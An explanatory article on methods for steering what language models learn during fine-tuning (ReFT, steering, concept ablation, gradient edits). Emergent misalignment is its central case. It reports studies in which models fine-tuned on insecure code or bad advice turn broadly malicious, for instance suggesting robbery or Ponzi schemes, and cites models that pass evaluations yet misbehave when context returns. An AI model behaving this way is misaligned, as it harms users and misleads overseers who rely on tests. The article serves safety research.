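# Intervening on internal representations during training to control what models learn

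## What does it mean to intervene on a representation during training?

In a training-time intervention on representations, developers change a language model's internal activations, or the training signal that reaches them, while fine-tuning the model. The aim is selective learning, in which the model learns a wanted behaviour from the training data without learning an unwanted one that the same data could teach. Researchers mostly judge these methods by held-out behaviour, meaning what the trained model does on prompts that weren't used in training or in designing the intervention. Any further causal support for the methods would have to come from evidence about what happens inside the model.

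### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each one. It revises the list in stages, called layers, and turns the last version into a probability for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called the activation, or hidden state, written h. For example, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open model that Nadaf (2026) studied in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, has 48 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives instead of overwriting it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, describes this running sum as the residual stream, a passive channel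 through which the parts of the model pass information. Every later layer can use what an early layer adds unless something cancels it.

Few of the 5,120 numbers stand for a single concept. One number, or neuron, may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers alike. A common explanation is superposition, which means that a model can fit far more than n concepts into n numbers if each concept has its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, and only a few concepts are active at a time. If v is a direction of length one, the inner product h·v measures how strongly the concept is present. Treating concepts as single directions is a working assumption with known exceptions. For example, Mueller and colleagues mention features for days of the week that lie on a circle, which no single direction captures.

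Researchers find directions in two main ways. One is to average the activations over responses that show a trait and subtract the average over responses that show its opposite. The other is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Each feature is called an SAE latent and has its own direction. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) worked with a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4o and named one of them "toxic persona". An SAE describes activations, but researchers need a separate experiment to find out whether the model uses what a latent describes.

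### Fine-tuning and the gradient at an activation

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Most of the experiments here use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the response paired with each prompt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a per-token update, in contrast to methods that score whole responses. The loss L is high when the model gives the correct next tokens a low probability, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce it.

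Many experiments train only a small set of added weights, known as low-rank adapters (LoRA). The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training fits two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W is a square matrix of width 5,120, it has about 26 million entries, while B and A at rank 32 together have about 330,000. An adapter is therefore a change to the weights, though it is easy to confuse with an edit to the activations, which needs its own operation every time the model runs.

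In each training step, the forward pass computes the activations, the output and the loss L. The backward pass then computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each intermediate quantity, including the activations. For an activation h, this is the activation gradient, ∂L/∂h, and its negative is the direction in which a small movement of h would lower the loss. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) call the negative gradient amplifying when it points further along a trait direction and attenuating when it points the opposite way.

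Training changes h only through the weights, because the model recomputes h for every input and only the weights persist. In the simplest case, the model multiplies an input a by a matrix W and adds the result, Wa, to the residual stream. If g is the gradient at h, the gradient for W is the outer product of g and a, and one plain gradient step of size η changes W's output on that same input by −η‖a‖²g. The step therefore moves the activation against its gradient, but it does so by changing weights that the model also uses for every other input, so training on code can change the model's answers about money.

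### More than one lesson fits the data

Several rules often fit the same fine-tuning data but give different outputs on other inputs. The older name for this problem is *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain but can behave very differently in use. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in training on human preferences, where the reward favours some features that merely correlate with the preference labels and that nobody meant to reward.

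The usual example in this field is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task becomes broadly harmful. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and also produced it by training on bad advice about subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ten quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. Both "give bad advice about cars" and "be a malicious character" fit the training set, which contains nothing to distinguish them.

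The effect varies across models and questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models on insecure and on secure code and measured only the difference in misalignment between the two, because any fine-tuning can slightly weaken alignment. They found the effect in GPT-4o, but consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a pre-registered set of 48.

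Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that a model can learn a narrow task without becoming misaligned. They saved checkpoints during training and found that models had acquired on average 93% of the task skill before misalignment appeared. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for such a model by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Both results can hold, because a model may perform the task well before its training loss reaches its minimum. Together they show that optimisation can't be relied on to find the benign solution by itself, which is much of the reason for intervening.

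Researchers still disagree about why the narrow lesson spreads. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) groups the explanations by proposed cause: a misaligned persona already latent in the model, the intent or context implied by the data, or properties of the training process itself. Representation methods rely heavily on the persona explanation. If the training process is the better explanation, a direction labelled "evil" could be a by-product of the change, and intervening on it could be a poor way to stop that change.

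### Mediators, and interventions on a finished model

A mediator is an internal variable through which a cause affects an outcome. For a model already in use, the picture is a short chain:

input → activation → output

Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal may depend on a representation of toxicity, or of something that often accompanies toxicity in the data, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Either representation leads to the same behavior on many prompts, but only a model that relies on toxicity itself is likely to behave safely on new ones.

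To test whether a representation affects a model's output, researchers change it during the forward pass. Ablation removes information by setting the activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. To ablate a single direction, given by a unit vector v, the experimenter subtracts the activation's component along it, h′ = h − (h·v)v. Addition, usually called steering, inserts information, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Patching replaces an activation with the value it took on a different input. Suppose a model refuses one request and answers another. If copying an activation from the answered request into the refused one stops the refusal, that activation carried something the refusal depended on.

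In these experiments, the weights and everything upstream of the edit are the same in both runs, so any difference in the output must have come through the edited activation. Wang and colleagues used this to separate latents that cause misalignment from those that only accompany it. They ranked latents by how much fine-tuning had raised their activity, steered with each of the top 1,000, and narrowed them to ten. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona latent produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed them. They capped the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) applies the same two-sided test to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, arguing that a shift in activation is by itself "only correlational".

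Negative results are harder to interpret. Mueller and colleagues note that when an experimenter ablates one attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens), other heads sometimes compensate. An ablation that has no effect therefore does not prove that the component played no role.

### Places to intervene in training

During training, the developer instead uses the same edits to change what the weights learn, and can apply them at three points in the training step.

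Most methods edit the forward pass. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains the edit itself and keeps the rest of the model frozen. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) projects chosen directions out of the activations while the weights learn. Preventative steering adds a trait's direction during fine-tuning so that the model learns the trait less. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses preventative steering as a baseline, adds the vector at every token position on every forward pass and removes it at deployment. Steering a finished model is different because it leaves the weights unchanged. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tests both approaches with the same vectors, adding them during fine-tuning in one arm and subtracting them from the original model as it generates in the other.

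A forward edit also changes the backward pass, in a way that depends on the edit. If the model projects a direction v out of an activation h, the gradient that returns to h has no component along v, because moving h along v doesn't change the edited activation and so can't affect the loss through it. If the model instead adds a fixed vector to h, the gradient passes back through the addition unchanged. However, later layers compute that gradient using the shifted activation, so its direction can differ from what it would be without the edit.

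A developer can also add a penalty to the loss instead of editing activations directly. Training then minimises L + λP, where L is the original loss, P measures how far chosen activations have moved, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalise a small set of SAE latents only when fine-tuning pushes them beyond their level in a frozen copy of the original model, in the direction associated with misalignment.

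The developer can also change the gradient itself as it passes back through the network. As a diagnostic, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" responses for one epoch (a single pass through the data) and forced the gradient component along the "evil" direction to take the attenuating sign at every layer. The model's judged evil expression was 0.5 out of 100, compared with 90.0 without the intervention. Deleting the component instead left the score at 89.6. Forcing the sign for longer than one epoch wrecked the model's coherence, so the technique is not a practical defence.

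| Place | Change during fine-tuning | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, lasting edit | ReFT trains a small edit to the activations of a frozen model | The edit, at every use of the model |
| Forward pass, temporary edit | CAFT removes directions; preventative steering adds a vector | Only the weight changes learned under the edit |
| Loss | A penalty discourages movement in chosen activations | Only the weight changes learned under the penalty |
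| Backward pass | The developer forces or deletes part of the activation gradient | Only the weight changes learned from the altered signal |

Other interventions change training without acting directly on the model's internals. Bhalla and colleagues group steering with data filtering, changes to the reward, and inoculation prompting, in which a prompt asks for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and is removed afterwards. They regard all four as ways to "explain away" a concept so that the model has less reason to learn it. They may be right about the purpose, but a prompt does not single out an internal variable, so inoculation prompting involves no claim about which representation carries the behaviour.

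An experiment by Nadaf suggests that where the intervention is applied matters in practice. He extracted a four-dimensional "persona" subspace (a set of four directions) at each of several layers of the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then trained the model on harmful data with that subspace projected out of the activations. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting the subspace out of the weight gradient instead had almost no effect, with a rate of 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the projection. Projecting it out of an already misaligned model's activations during text generation removed about a third of the misalignment. This is a single-author preprint on one model, and the activation and weight-gradient runs trained different sets of modules, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. The weight-gradient result does agree with Grant and colleagues' finding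 that deleting a gradient component is a weak defence.

### What a comparison of runs leaves open

The guiding question is whether these methods have any causal justification beyond the behaviour that researchers observe in held-out tests. Researchers can start two training runs from the same model and data, intervene in only one, and compare how the finished models behave. With enough random seeds, a difference shows that the intervention changed behaviour, but not that the change came through the representation the method names.

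When an experimenter edits an activation in a finished model, the weights hold still and the effect has to pass through the edit. In training, the edit bends every weight update that follows, in all the trainable layers, for hundreds of steps, and then in most methods it disappears. The developer is left with two models that differ in a great many weights. The chain of interest is now longer:

training data → change in a representation → held-out behaviour

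Comparing training runs shows only the intervention and its outcome, not the process connecting them. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues point out that the total effect of changing an input does not directly implicate any component of the model, because it depends only on the input.

The same improvement on a held-out test could have several less interesting explanations. The intervention may have slowed learning in general, or any disturbance of the same size might have worked. The model may also have tied the bad behaviour to some cue that the test prompts lack. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats this last explanation as a real possibility, citing interventions after which models pass standard evaluations but misbehave when the right context returns.

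Controls can rule out some of these explanations, but Nadaf's experiment leaves others open. Removing a random subspace of the same size left misalignment at 27.5%, so mere disturbance is an unlikely explanation. The persona subspace overlapped with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, but the result held after he removed the overlap. However, performance on the narrow task also collapsed. Adherence to the harmful advice that the model was supposed to learn fell from 0.902 to 0.000, partly because the same alignment scores determine both adherence and misalignment. The projection may have removed a structure specific to misalignment or the model's capacity to represent any bad character, and Nadaf did not run the measurement that would distinguish these possibilities.

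## How does representation fine-tuning work?

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains a small edit to the activations of a frozen model. The form of the edit comes from the interchange intervention, an experiment that researchers run on already trained models to find out what their activations represent.

### Swapping part of an activation

An interchange intervention uses patching to test a hypothesis about how a network solves a task. The experimenter first writes the hypothesis as a causal model, a small set of variables and rules, then copies part of the network's activation from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). The experimenter makes the same swap in the causal model to predict the network's output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, score a causal model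 by the share of swaps on which the predicted and actual outputs agree, which they call interchange intervention accuracy.

Their running example is a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The causal model has one variable for each input, and its output is true if both are true. The network has two hidden units, h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and outputs true when their sum exceeds 1.8. It is correct on all four possible inputs.

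If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), swapping the first variable makes both variables in the causal model true, so it predicts "true". In the network, swapping h₁ raises it from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false". Although the network behaves perfectly without interventions, its first hidden unit doesn't correspond to the first variable of the causal model.

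The variable exists in other coordinates. The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes both of them. If the experimenter rotates the activation back, swaps the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true", as predicted. This is a distributed interchange intervention, which swaps values along directions that can involve many neurons.

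In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues find it by gradient descent, a procedure they call distributed alignment search (DAS). They use the causal model to work out what each swap ought to do, then adjust the rotation until the network's outputs agree, without touching the network's weights. (Interchange intervention training, a related method, changes the weights instead.)

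Suppose an activation has d numbers and the variable occupies r directions. Let R be an r × d matrix whose rows are those directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. If h_b is the activation on the base input and h_s the activation on the source input, the swap gives

h_b + Rᵀ(Rh_s − Rh_b)

The product Rh_b gives the base activation's r coordinates in the subspace, and Rh_s gives the source's. Rᵀ turns the difference, Rh_s − Rh_b, back into a vector of d numbers. Adding this vector to h_b replaces the base's coordinates in the subspace with the source's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

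### From the swap to a trainable edit

*ReFT* (2024) turns this experiment into a training method by dispensing with the source input. In its main version, low-rank linear subspace ReFT (LoReFT), a learned formula supplies the coordinates that would have come from the source:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here h is the activation the model has just computed, and Φ(h) is the edited activation that goes on to the next layer. R defines the subspace, as before. W is a second r × d matrix, and b is a list of r numbers. The new coordinates are Wh + b, so they depend on the activation. Because the rows of R have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying the edited activation by R gives exactly Wh + b, which means the new coordinates replace the old ones.

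Ablation and steering are both special cases of this formula. If W and b are zero, the edit removes the activation's component in the subspace, which at rank 1 is the ablation h − (h·v)v. If W equals R, the edit is steering, because it adds the same vector, Rᵀb, to every activation.

As an example, suppose an activation has three numbers, h = (2, 1, 3), the subspace has rank 1, with R = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and training has produced W = (0.5, 0, 1) and b = 1.

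- The present coordinate is Rh = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
- The new coordinate is Wh + b = 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 1 = 5.
- The edit makes up the difference of 3 by adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.8, 2.4, 0).
- The edited activation is (3.8, 3.4, 3).

A real interchange with the source activation (5, 2.5, −4) would have given the same result, because that activation also has a coordinate of 5 along R. LoReFT produces this result without running the model on a source input. The new coordinate, Wh + b, also depends on components of the activation outside the subspace. If the original activation were (2, 1, 0), its coordinate along R would still be 2, but Wh + b would also be 2, so the edit would change nothing.

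During training, the developer freezes the language model and adjusts only R, W and b, using the ordinary loss on the correct response tokens. For classification tasks, the developer also trains a small output layer. At rank 4 in a model of width 5,120, a single edit has 40,964 trainable numbers. The developer chooses which layers to edit, how many token positions to edit at the beginning and end of the prompt, and whether positions in the same layer share an edit.

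In this form, LoReFT edits only the prompt's activations. These edits affect the tokens the model generates only through attention to the prompt.

*ReFT* also includes a simpler version, DiReFT:

Φ(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

Unlike LoReFT, DiReFT does not subtract the old coordinates or require the directions to have length one and be at right angles to each other. It amounts to LoRA applied directly to activations. With the numbers above (W₂ = R and W₁ = W), DiReFT would add 5 to the old coordinate of 2, giving 7, whereas LoReFT sets it to 5.

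LoReFT and DiReFT can represent exactly the same edits, and differ only in which ones training is likely to find. Choosing W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R makes DiReFT reproduce any LoReFT edit. Conversely, changing the basis for the directions in W₂ and adjusting W and b to match puts any DiReFT edit into LoReFT's form. The same trained edit can therefore be written as a replacement or as an addition, which matters for the causal interpretation.

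### The results of 2024

The 2024 experiments compared ReFT with other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The percentages in brackets give the number of trained parameters relative to the model's size.

| Task | Model | LoReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning, mean accuracy on eight datasets | LLaMA-7B | 80.2 (0.031%) | 74.7 (0.826%) |
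| Arithmetic, mean accuracy on four datasets | LLaMA-7B | 42.6 (0.031%) | 46.9 (0.826%) |
| Instruction following, win rate against an older OpenAI model | Llama-2 7B | 85.6 (0.0039%) | 81.5 (0.1245%) |
| GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests | RoBERTa-large | 88.2 (0.014%) | 88.1 (0.225%) |

DiReFT usually scored slightly below LoReFT. Both did worse than LoRA at arithmetic, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. *ReFT* attributes this to the difficulty of the task and to edits to the prompt having less effect as the output grows longer. The LoRA scores came from earlier papers, so the comparison wasn't a single controlled experiment. Even so, the results were strong for the time, and they showed that a very small edit to activations could achieve much of what fine-tuning does.

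### How the method stands now

Later comparisons have been less favourable to LoReFT, particularly on larger models. The main benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tests how well different methods can make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is low if any one of them is low.

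Prompting scored an average of 0.894 across 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models, compared with 0.741 for LoReFT and 0.615 for LoRA. Steering with a difference of mean activations scored 0.239, and steering with SAE latents scored 0.165. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which scored 0.543. It learns one direction and uses it both to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

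The low SAE score may be due in large part to how the experimenters chose the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs come close to the benchmark's LoRA score when a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents.

AxBench also shows that a direction can detect a concept well but steer the model poorly. A linear probe, a classifier trained on activations, was among the best detectors, scoring 0.940, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Steering along the probe's direction scored only 0.098.

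In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to larger models and trained steering vectors by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. The scores below are for methods trained on the ordinary language-modelling loss.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
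| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| LoReFT | 0.768 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoRA | 0.710 | 0.578 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |

The Gemma-3 tests used fewer concepts and longer answers, so the scores are best compared within a column. LoReFT led on the smallest model but came last on the two largest, behind even a method that learns only a single direction. A preference-based loss raised LoReFT's score on the 27B model to 0.436, still far behind the others. The experimenters suggest that a more thorough search for training settings might help, so the low scores may not be inherent to LoReFT. They do fit poorly with the high reliability rating that *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review, gives LoReFT based on the original 2024 results.

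ReFT's practice of editing only the prompt has lasted better. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to steering vectors and trained each vector's strength along with its direction. Their best version, which edits a few prompt tokens, scored higher than prompting on Gemma-2 2B (0.803 against 0.698) and Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 against 1.060), but lower on Gemma-2 9B (0.905 against 1.075). On a short test of school mathematics, steering Qwen2.5-32B this way cut its accuracy from 97.0% to 79.2%. Applying a vector to every token cut it to 6.9%, while prompting for the same concepts lowered it only to 93.4%.

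ReFT is still competitive with LoRA for ordinary fine-tuning to learn a task. In *PreFT*, Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose DiReFT over LoReFT because they found it more effective, reversing the 2024 ranking. In instruction tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, DiReFT applied to every token had a best average score of 52.7, compared with 51.3 for LoRA, though LoRA was slightly ahead on the 1B model. DiReFT also matched LoRA on school mathematics after reinforcement learning, with best scores of 68.2% and 67.0%, so the weakness at arithmetic found in 2024 doesn't seem to apply to activation edits in general.

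Editing only the prompt caused problems on long outputs. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues trained models to write texts of a requested length. With prompt-only DiReFT, the model wrote far too much, and on most requests for 2,000 words or more it ran on to the 32,000-token limit. The researchers had expected the edit's effect to fade as the text went on. Neither a prompt-only LoRA adapter nor DiReFT applied to every token produced these overlong texts.

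Hill (2025), in *HEFT*, combined the two approaches by training Llama-2-7B with LoRA and then with LoReFT on a set of yes/no questions. Three epochs of each gave 85.17% accuracy, compared with 85.05% for twenty epochs of LoRA alone and 83.36% for twenty of LoReFT alone. The combination beat LoRA by only about four questions out of 3,270, though Hill calls the result a profound synergy. Hill also did not test three epochs of LoRA alone, so LoReFT may have contributed little.

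### What the link to causal experiments is worth

DAS and LoReFT both use gradient descent to find a subspace in a frozen model, but they have different training objectives. In DAS, the causal model specifies what each swap should do, and the inserted coordinates are ones the network computed on a real input. If the swaps have the predicted effects, that is good evidence that the subspace held the variable. LoReFT trains R, W and b together to lower the loss on a task, without a source input, causal model or predicted swap. The coordinates they produce may be ones the model never reaches by itself.

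The three-number example shows why good performance isn't evidence of what the subspace originally held. Suppose the coordinate along R is 2 on every ordinary input, but a later layer would make the model output "yes" if the coordinate rose above 4. The original model can't use this coordinate to tell inputs apart, because it never varies. An interchange intervention would replace 2 with 2 and change nothing. LoReFT could still learn to set the coordinate to 5 whenever "yes" is the right answer, because W can draw on information anywhere in the activation. Accuracy would then rise even though the subspace had never held a variable that the model used.

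Nobody has shown that LoReFT usually works this way, and in some cases it may well find a variable that the model already used. Task accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. *ReFT* acknowledges the problem, stating that the method may work because it "creates new causal pathways or modifies the strength of some existing ones", and leaves it to future research to find out which.

"ReFT: Representation Finetuning for Language Models" argues that researchers should be wary of interpreting neurons one at a time, because low-rank edits to a few activations can make a base model follow instructions. This is a reasonable inference from the results. The paper also calls ReFT more interpretable than earlier parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, but that is harder to support from its main experiments, which measure accuracy and win rates.

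*Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) takes the causal language further. It applies LoReFT's formula to image classifiers and treats Wh + b as a substitute for a counterfactual activation. If a classifier mistakes a Samoyed for a spotted dog, the edit should move the image's activation towards that of a Samoyed. The loss includes such a target activation, so the causal description fits this method better than it fits the original LoReFT. Reaching the target still shows only what the edit produces, and the subspace may not have played that causal role beforehand. Some other methods called ReFT are even less connected to interchange interventions. The form in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) rescales and shifts each number in the activation separately, with no learned subspace.

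Researchers can misinterpret a variable even after an interchange experiment. Geiger and colleagues tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence implies another, and found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words, from which the model could compute the relation later. Since even a subspace that passes every swap can be mislabelled, one chosen only to lower a task loss needs much more evidence before anyone labels it.

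Unlike training methods that remove their intervention afterwards, ReFT lets researchers say exactly where the learned change is, even if they can't say what it represents. The original weights never change, so any difference in behaviour must be caused by the edit, as it is when an experimenter edits a finished model.

ReFT minimises the same loss on the same data as ordinary fine-tuning, so it isn't a method of selective learning. If training on bad advice about cars can teach a model both a narrow habit of giving such advice and a malicious character, the loss doesn't steer R away from the directions associated with the character. To keep the model from learning through those directions, a developer has to identify them before training and block them while the weights change.

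## How does ablating a concept during fine-tuning change what is learned?

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks chosen directions in a model's activations during fine-tuning, then unblocks them when training ends. A model that can't use a concept during training has to fit the data in some other way, which the developer hopes is the intended one.

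### The procedure

The developer first looks for candidate directions. In the original method, as Nadaf describes it, this means comparing the original model with a copy already fine-tuned on the problem data, so the developer has to train a misaligned model to use the method. One version, CAFT-PCA, uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Another, CAFT-SAE, takes its directions from the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

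Someone then has to judge which candidates represent an unwanted concept, for example by reading the texts on which each is most active. A direction that changed a lot in fine-tuning may represent the task itself, so ablating every candidate could keep the model from learning the task. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) object that developers often won't know what to look for, since emergent misalignment came as a surprise.

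Suppose the activation has d numbers and the developer has chosen r directions. Let V be a d × r matrix whose columns are those directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. On every forward pass in training, the model replaces the activation h at the chosen layers with

h′ = (I − VVᵀ)h

The projection sets the activation's r coordinates in the subspace to zero during fine-tuning. The data and the loss function stay the same. After fine-tuning, the developer removes the projection, which leaves a model with the original architecture and new weights.

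Later researchers have found other sources for V. To find his persona subspace, Nadaf ran the unmodified model on the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The response is identical both times, so the difference in its activations reflects the described speaker and not the content.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues find the unwanted direction without labels by running an ordinary fine-tune and taking the strongest single component of the weight change at each site. They prove that this works if the unwanted factor pushes in the same direction on every training example, its effect is stronger than the task's, and the task's effect is spread over many components. Real datasets may not meet these conditions, though one component clearly stood out from the rest in their experiments.

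### What the projection does to the gradients

Let P = I − VVᵀ, and let g′ be the gradient of the loss at the edited activation h′. As with a single direction, the gradient passed back to the original activation h is Pg′, which has no component in V. If an earlier weight matrix W writes Wa directly into h, its gradient is the outer product of Pg′ and a. Since VᵀP = 0, a plain gradient step leaves VᵀW unchanged, so it doesn't train W to write more or less of the concept.

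Suppose a matrix U after the projection takes the edited activation h′ as input and outputs Uh′. If q is the gradient at that output, the gradient for U is the outer product of q and h′. Multiplying it by any direction v in V gives q(h′·v), which is zero because h′ has no component along v. So U's response to the concept doesn't change either.

Both results are exact only for plain gradient descent on full weight matrices. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, so a step can pick up a component along V. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found that this kind of leak was small in a related method that projects weight gradients. On average, the share of the weight change along the blocked component was 0.015, compared with 0.718 in an ordinary fine-tune.

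A low-rank adapter (LoRA) usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product Av is non-zero from the start. As B grows, the adapter acquires a response to the concept, BAv, that no training example has tested. This response has no effect until the projection is removed.

### What remains when the projection comes off

Weights that already respond to V still do so after CAFT, which stops training from strengthening that response but creates no pressure to weaken it. Nadaf's experiments show how strong such a response can be before any fine-tuning. When he added his persona subspace to the activations of the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, misaligned answers rose with the strength of the addition, reaching 45.4%, while almost all the answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.

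*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes what is needed to permanently remove a concept from a small network that holds it in a known dimension. The developer has to stop the first half of the network from writing to that dimension and the second half from reading it. CAFT does neither, so it is better understood as a way to prevent new learning than to delete a concept.

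Later layers can also restore the direction during training. The projection sets the coordinates to zero at one layer, but the next layer adds its output to the residual stream and can recompute the concept from correlated information elsewhere in the activation. Any layer that reads the restored coordinates before the next projection can learn from them, and gradients along V can then reach the weights that restored them. Nadaf projected at layers 18, 24 and 30 of a 48-layer model, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues projected at 10 of 28 layers, so both left layers without a projection where this could happen.

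Training can also move the concept by accident. W writes VᵀWa along the blocked directions. VᵀW stays fixed, but the input a comes from earlier layers whose weights are changing for other reasons, so VᵀWa can drift a long way without affecting the training loss. Once the projection is removed, the old weights receive whatever value VᵀWa has reached.

### Two cues for one label

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trace emergent misalignment to two features that occur together in the training data. The people who compiled the insecure-code dataset asked for vulnerabilities that looked deliberately hidden, so every example combined the coding task with a malicious persona. A model with two weights is enough to show how ablation changes what is learned from such data.

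Suppose an intended cue c and a spurious cue s both equal the label, which is +1 or −1, on every training example. The model predicts w_c·c + w_s·s and learns by gradient descent on the squared error, starting with both weights at zero. Because the cues always match during training, each step raises both weights equally, and they stop at 0.5 each. On a new input where s = −c, the prediction is 0.5c − 0.5c = 0, which favors neither label.

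If the developer ablates s during training, w_s gets no gradient and stays at zero, while w_c rises to 1. Once the projection is removed, the model predicts c, which is correct regardless of s.

However, a pretrained model is unlikely to start with both weights at zero. If it starts with w_c = 0 and w_s = 0.3, ordinary training splits the remaining error equally and ends with weights of 0.35 on c and 0.65 on s. When s = −c, the prediction is then −0.3c, which has the wrong sign. Ablating s during training instead gives c a weight of 1 and leaves the weight on s at 0.3. The prediction is then 0.7c, which has the right sign but is smaller than it should be because of the remaining weight on s.

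The more serious problem is a copy of s that the developer missed. Suppose the activation also contains s at half strength, in a direction outside V, and all weights again start at zero. The copy gets half as much gradient as c, so its weight grows half as fast, and training ends with a weight of 0.8 on c and 0.4 on the copy. When s = −c, the prediction is 0.8c − 0.4 × 0.5c = 0.6c, while the right value is c.

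For a copy of strength k, the prediction is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²) times the right value. A weak copy therefore does little harm, but a copy as strong as s reduces the prediction to zero, the same as with no ablation. Language models may well use such copies, since Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw signs of rerouting when they trained for longer under their penalty on SAE latents.

### Results on language models

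Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report figures for the original CAFT on a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained to write insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.5% for CAFT-PCA and 2.4% for CAFT-SAE. The model wrote vulnerable code on 93.9% of held-out requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 84.8% with CAFT-PCA and 87.3% with CAFT-SAE. The rate before fine-tuning was 39.9%, so CAFT-PCA kept about 83% of the increase. The CAFT figures appear to come from the original paper rather than new runs, so small differences from the other methods in the comparison may not mean much.

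Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also object to the method in principle. They argue that the developer should remove the spurious correlation but keep the concept, because the pretrained model may need it for the task. Their own method therefore blocks part of the weight gradient and leaves the activations intact. Bhalla and colleagues similarly distinguish ablating a concept's representation from changing how much the concept contributes to the reward.

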